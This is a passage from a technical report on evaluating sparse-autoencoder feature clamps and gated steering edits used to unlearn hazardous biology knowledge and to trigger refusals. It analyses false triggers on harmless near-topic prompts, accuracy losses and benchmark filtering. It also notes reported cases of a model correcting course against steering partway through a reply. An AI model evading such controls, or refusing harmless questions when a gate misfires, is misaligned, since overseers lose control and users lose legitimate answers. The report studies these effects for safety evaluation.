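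Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring q and d separately. Counting false triggers only requires running the model up to the trigger's layer, without generating answers, so it is practical on very large sets of harmless prompts. To estimate d, they can run the model with and without the clamp on the harmless prompts that set off the rule. Most published results give only the combined average. For example, Khoriaty and colleagues' refusal clamp lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.6 points. That drop could come from a rule that fires on 11% of questions and reduces the model to guessing, or from one that fires on twice as many questions and does half the damage on each.

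### The cost of reconstruction

r is nonzero if the system replaces h with the SAE's reconstruction on every token. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of the reconstruction alone, with no feature clamped. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, TruthfulQA rose from 65.0% to 66.3%, and GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. They conclude that the reconstruction leaves performance largely unaffected. The two gains may well be noise, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 2.3-point fall is probably real. It is larger than the average loss in the invented example above.

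The usual measure of reconstruction quality can make this cost look negligible. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

loss recovered = (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss when predicting the next token, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces h, and H_0 is its loss when zeros replace h. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12. The score is 9.8/10 = 0.98, which sounds nearly perfect, yet the prediction loss has risen by 10% on every input. The score is high because a model that receives only zeros performs terribly.

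Editing only the difference, as in the clamp formula at the start of the report, avoids this loss because h stays unchanged when the rule does not fire. O'Brien and colleagues clamp this way, so the losses in the first table come from the clamp itself.

Karvonen and colleagues usually add the SAE's error back, but they make an exception for RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still identify French as the language Parisians speak. Adding the error back often lowered the RAVEL score by about 0.02, probably because the error contains part of the original fact. In unlearning, adding it back could likewise preserve some hazardous knowledge despite the clamp, along with the harmless knowledge.

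### Four subjects and twenty-four answer orders

Karvonen and colleagues turned Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment into a standard test for SAEs. The test tries sixteen settings for each SAE, combining two limits on how often a feature may fire on the retain set (0.1% and 1% of tokens), two feature counts (10 and 20), and four clamp strengths from −25 to −200. As in the DSG experiments, it uses only the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options. It reports the lowest WMDP biology accuracy among the settings that keep at least 99% accuracy on the four unrelated MMLU subjects.

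The filter removes lucky guesses, but it also removes most of the questions. When Muhamed and colleagues applied it to gemma-2-2b-it, it kept 522 of 1,273 biology questions, 275 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, and 305 of 725 questions from the four MMLU subjects.

The filter tends to keep the questions that the model answers most confidently, so it understates the damage that weak edits do to the model's less certain knowledge. Suppose a weak edit moves 10 percentage points of probability from the right option to a wrong one. The model still answers correctly if it originally gave the two options 95% and 3%, but its answer changes if it gave them 40% and 35%. The problem is smaller for a clamp of −500, which is probably strong enough to change the answers to both kinds of question once it applies.

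The 99% limit also allows three wrong answers out of 305, and all three can come from one subject. DSG and the clamp from Farrell and colleagues both kept 100% accuracy on history, geography and computer science. They lost accuracy only on human aging, where DSG scored 97.6% and the other clamp 96.5%. These losses amount to two or three questions each, too few to establish a pattern, but human aging is the only one of the four subjects that overlaps much with biology and medicine.

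The four MMLU subjects are a reasonable sample for an edit that is always on. In the experiments with Phi-3 Mini, the stronger refusal clamp lowered scores on these subjects by an average of 34 points, compared with 33 for MMLU as a whole. The four subjects are a much worse sample for an edit triggered by a topic, because its damage is concentrated in subjects that resemble that topic.

Scoring methods also differ. O'Brien and colleagues extract the answer from the text the model writes, so an unusable reply counts as wrong. In one experiment they multiplied the refusal feature's value by a constant instead of clamping it. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%, far below guessing, so most replies contained no correct answer in a usable form. A test that compares the probabilities of the four options would have scored the same model at around 25%.

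That experiment also shows that a feature's own value can be a poor guide to when to edit. Multiplying zero by 500 gives zero, so the feature must have had a nonzero value on many harmless MMLU questions. It is unclear from the description whether this value was the feature's final activation or its score before the TopK step. If it was the score before TopK, the edit may have acted on tokens where the feature did not fire.

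### Harmless questions close to the topic

As with feature selection, the largest gap in these tests is the lack of harmless questions close to the topic. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers often build forget and retain sets with little overlap, which makes unlearning look better than it is. One of its examples is an ordinary medical question about treating migraine with Botox, whose active ingredient is a toxin that also appears in discussions of bioweapons. A test on geography and US history can't show how a clamp affects the model's answer to that question.

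*BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark that tests the overlap between forgotten and harmless material. Some of its queries combine a question on the forgotten subject with an unrelated harmless one, and some of its harmless questions include terms from the forgotten subject. The combined queries are hard for a rule that decides once per prompt, because clamping would spoil the harmless answer along with the dangerous one. The inserted terms test whether a trigger responds to a word or to the question's meaning.

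XSTest does something similar for refusal, with safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" It is useful for testing a general refusal trigger, but few of its prompts would test a trigger for virology.

A single set of near misses doesn't show how far the damage reaches. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses questions at graded distances from the topic. When the model has to forget the Challenger disaster, the closest harmless question asks for the year of the shuttle's first flight, and others are gradually less related. A separate group shares only a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The graded questions showed that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had forgotten far too much, although it had appeared to forget and retain well under an older evaluation that tested retention on the training questions. These models had unlearned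 through training instead of clamping, so the same test could be used for clamping, though the size of the effect may differ.

For a bioweapons trigger, the closest harmless questions might be about why flu vaccines need updating each year or how hospitals contain measles. More distant questions would cover finches and evolution, then cooking, then the French Revolution. Another group could share vocabulary with the topic but not its subject, such as questions about computer viruses and viral advertisements. The false-trigger rate at each distance would show where the rule stops firing, which a single average over MMLU cannot show.

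### Writing, instructions and longer replies

Fluency scores are meant to catch a model that still answers multiple-choice questions correctly but writes badly. Muhamed and colleagues used MT-Bench, on which DSG scored 7.78 and the unmodified model 7.36, with a reported variance of 0.16 across five runs. A gate that rarely fires leaves most replies unchanged, so it has no obvious way to improve the writing. If the 0.16 is a statistical variance, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the 0.42-point lead is about what chance would produce. Noise that large could also hide a moderate loss of fluency.

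Instruction-following tests can detect damage that multiple-choice tests miss. CC-Delta, for example, lost more on IFEval than on MMLU. But CC-Delta acts on every prompt, whereas a gated edit would rarely apply on IFEval, because most of its prompts are far from any hazardous subject. The IFEval score would therefore be a poor measure of how the model replies when the gate fires by mistake. Replies to harmless prompts that trigger the gate need to be graded separately.

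An edit can do more damage in longer replies. On Llama, a clamp of 3.0 on one refusal feature lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 53.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 7.1%. GSM8K is a mathematics test that requires the model to write out its reasoning, so a mistake anywhere in the reasoning can make the answer wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that adding a fixed vector at every step can make a model repeat a word or write overly rigid text. An edit that seems harmless when tested on one-letter answers may therefore be unusable in a chat.

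An average score also hides answers that changed in opposite directions. *CorrSteer* (2025), the method behind a baseline in the *REINS* comparison, counts them separately and reports a side-effect ratio, the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. On MMLU, one version of the method corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, a ratio of 0.21. The net gain of 515 would not have revealed the 182 new errors. The ratio was lower on tasks with one-token answers than on those with longer answers, where the effect of steering accumulates.

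### A fair comparison with a dense condition

Researchers could test whether feature triggers do less harm than dense conditions by using the design suggested for CC-Delta, with different gates controlling the same edit. At least four things should be kept equal across the gates.

1. Both gates should control the same edit, with the same strength, at the same layer and on the same tokens, and both should leave h untouched when they don't fire. Otherwise a difference in MMLU scores, for example between DSG and CAST, could come entirely from the edits. The two gates should also decide at the same level, either once per prompt or once per token.

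2. Both gates should have the same recall, the share of dangerous prompts on which they fire. Suppose a feature gate catches 94% of dangerous prompts and fires on 1% of harmless ones, while a dense gate catches 81% and fires on 0.5%. The dense gate's lower false-trigger rate may only reflect a stricter threshold. Researchers should lower that threshold on separate calibration data until the dense gate also catches 94%, and then compare false triggers. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% reliably takes about 4,700 independent harmless prompts per gate, roughly fifteen times the 305 MMLU questions in the filtered test.

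3. Both gates should face the same harmless prompts close to the topic, and the designers of both should have the same labelled examples to work with. Researchers should report false triggers for each distance from the topic. If they combine the results into one rate, they should weight the prompts by how often real users ask them, because a test made only of near misses would overstate the average harm.

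4. Both systems should produce full-length replies, which graders should sort into useful answers, refusals and broken text. The graders need to do this for triggered harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones. Holding a feature at its clamped value does not guarantee that the unwanted behavior stays away, since, as *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports, a model can correct its course partway through a reply while the steering still acts on every token.
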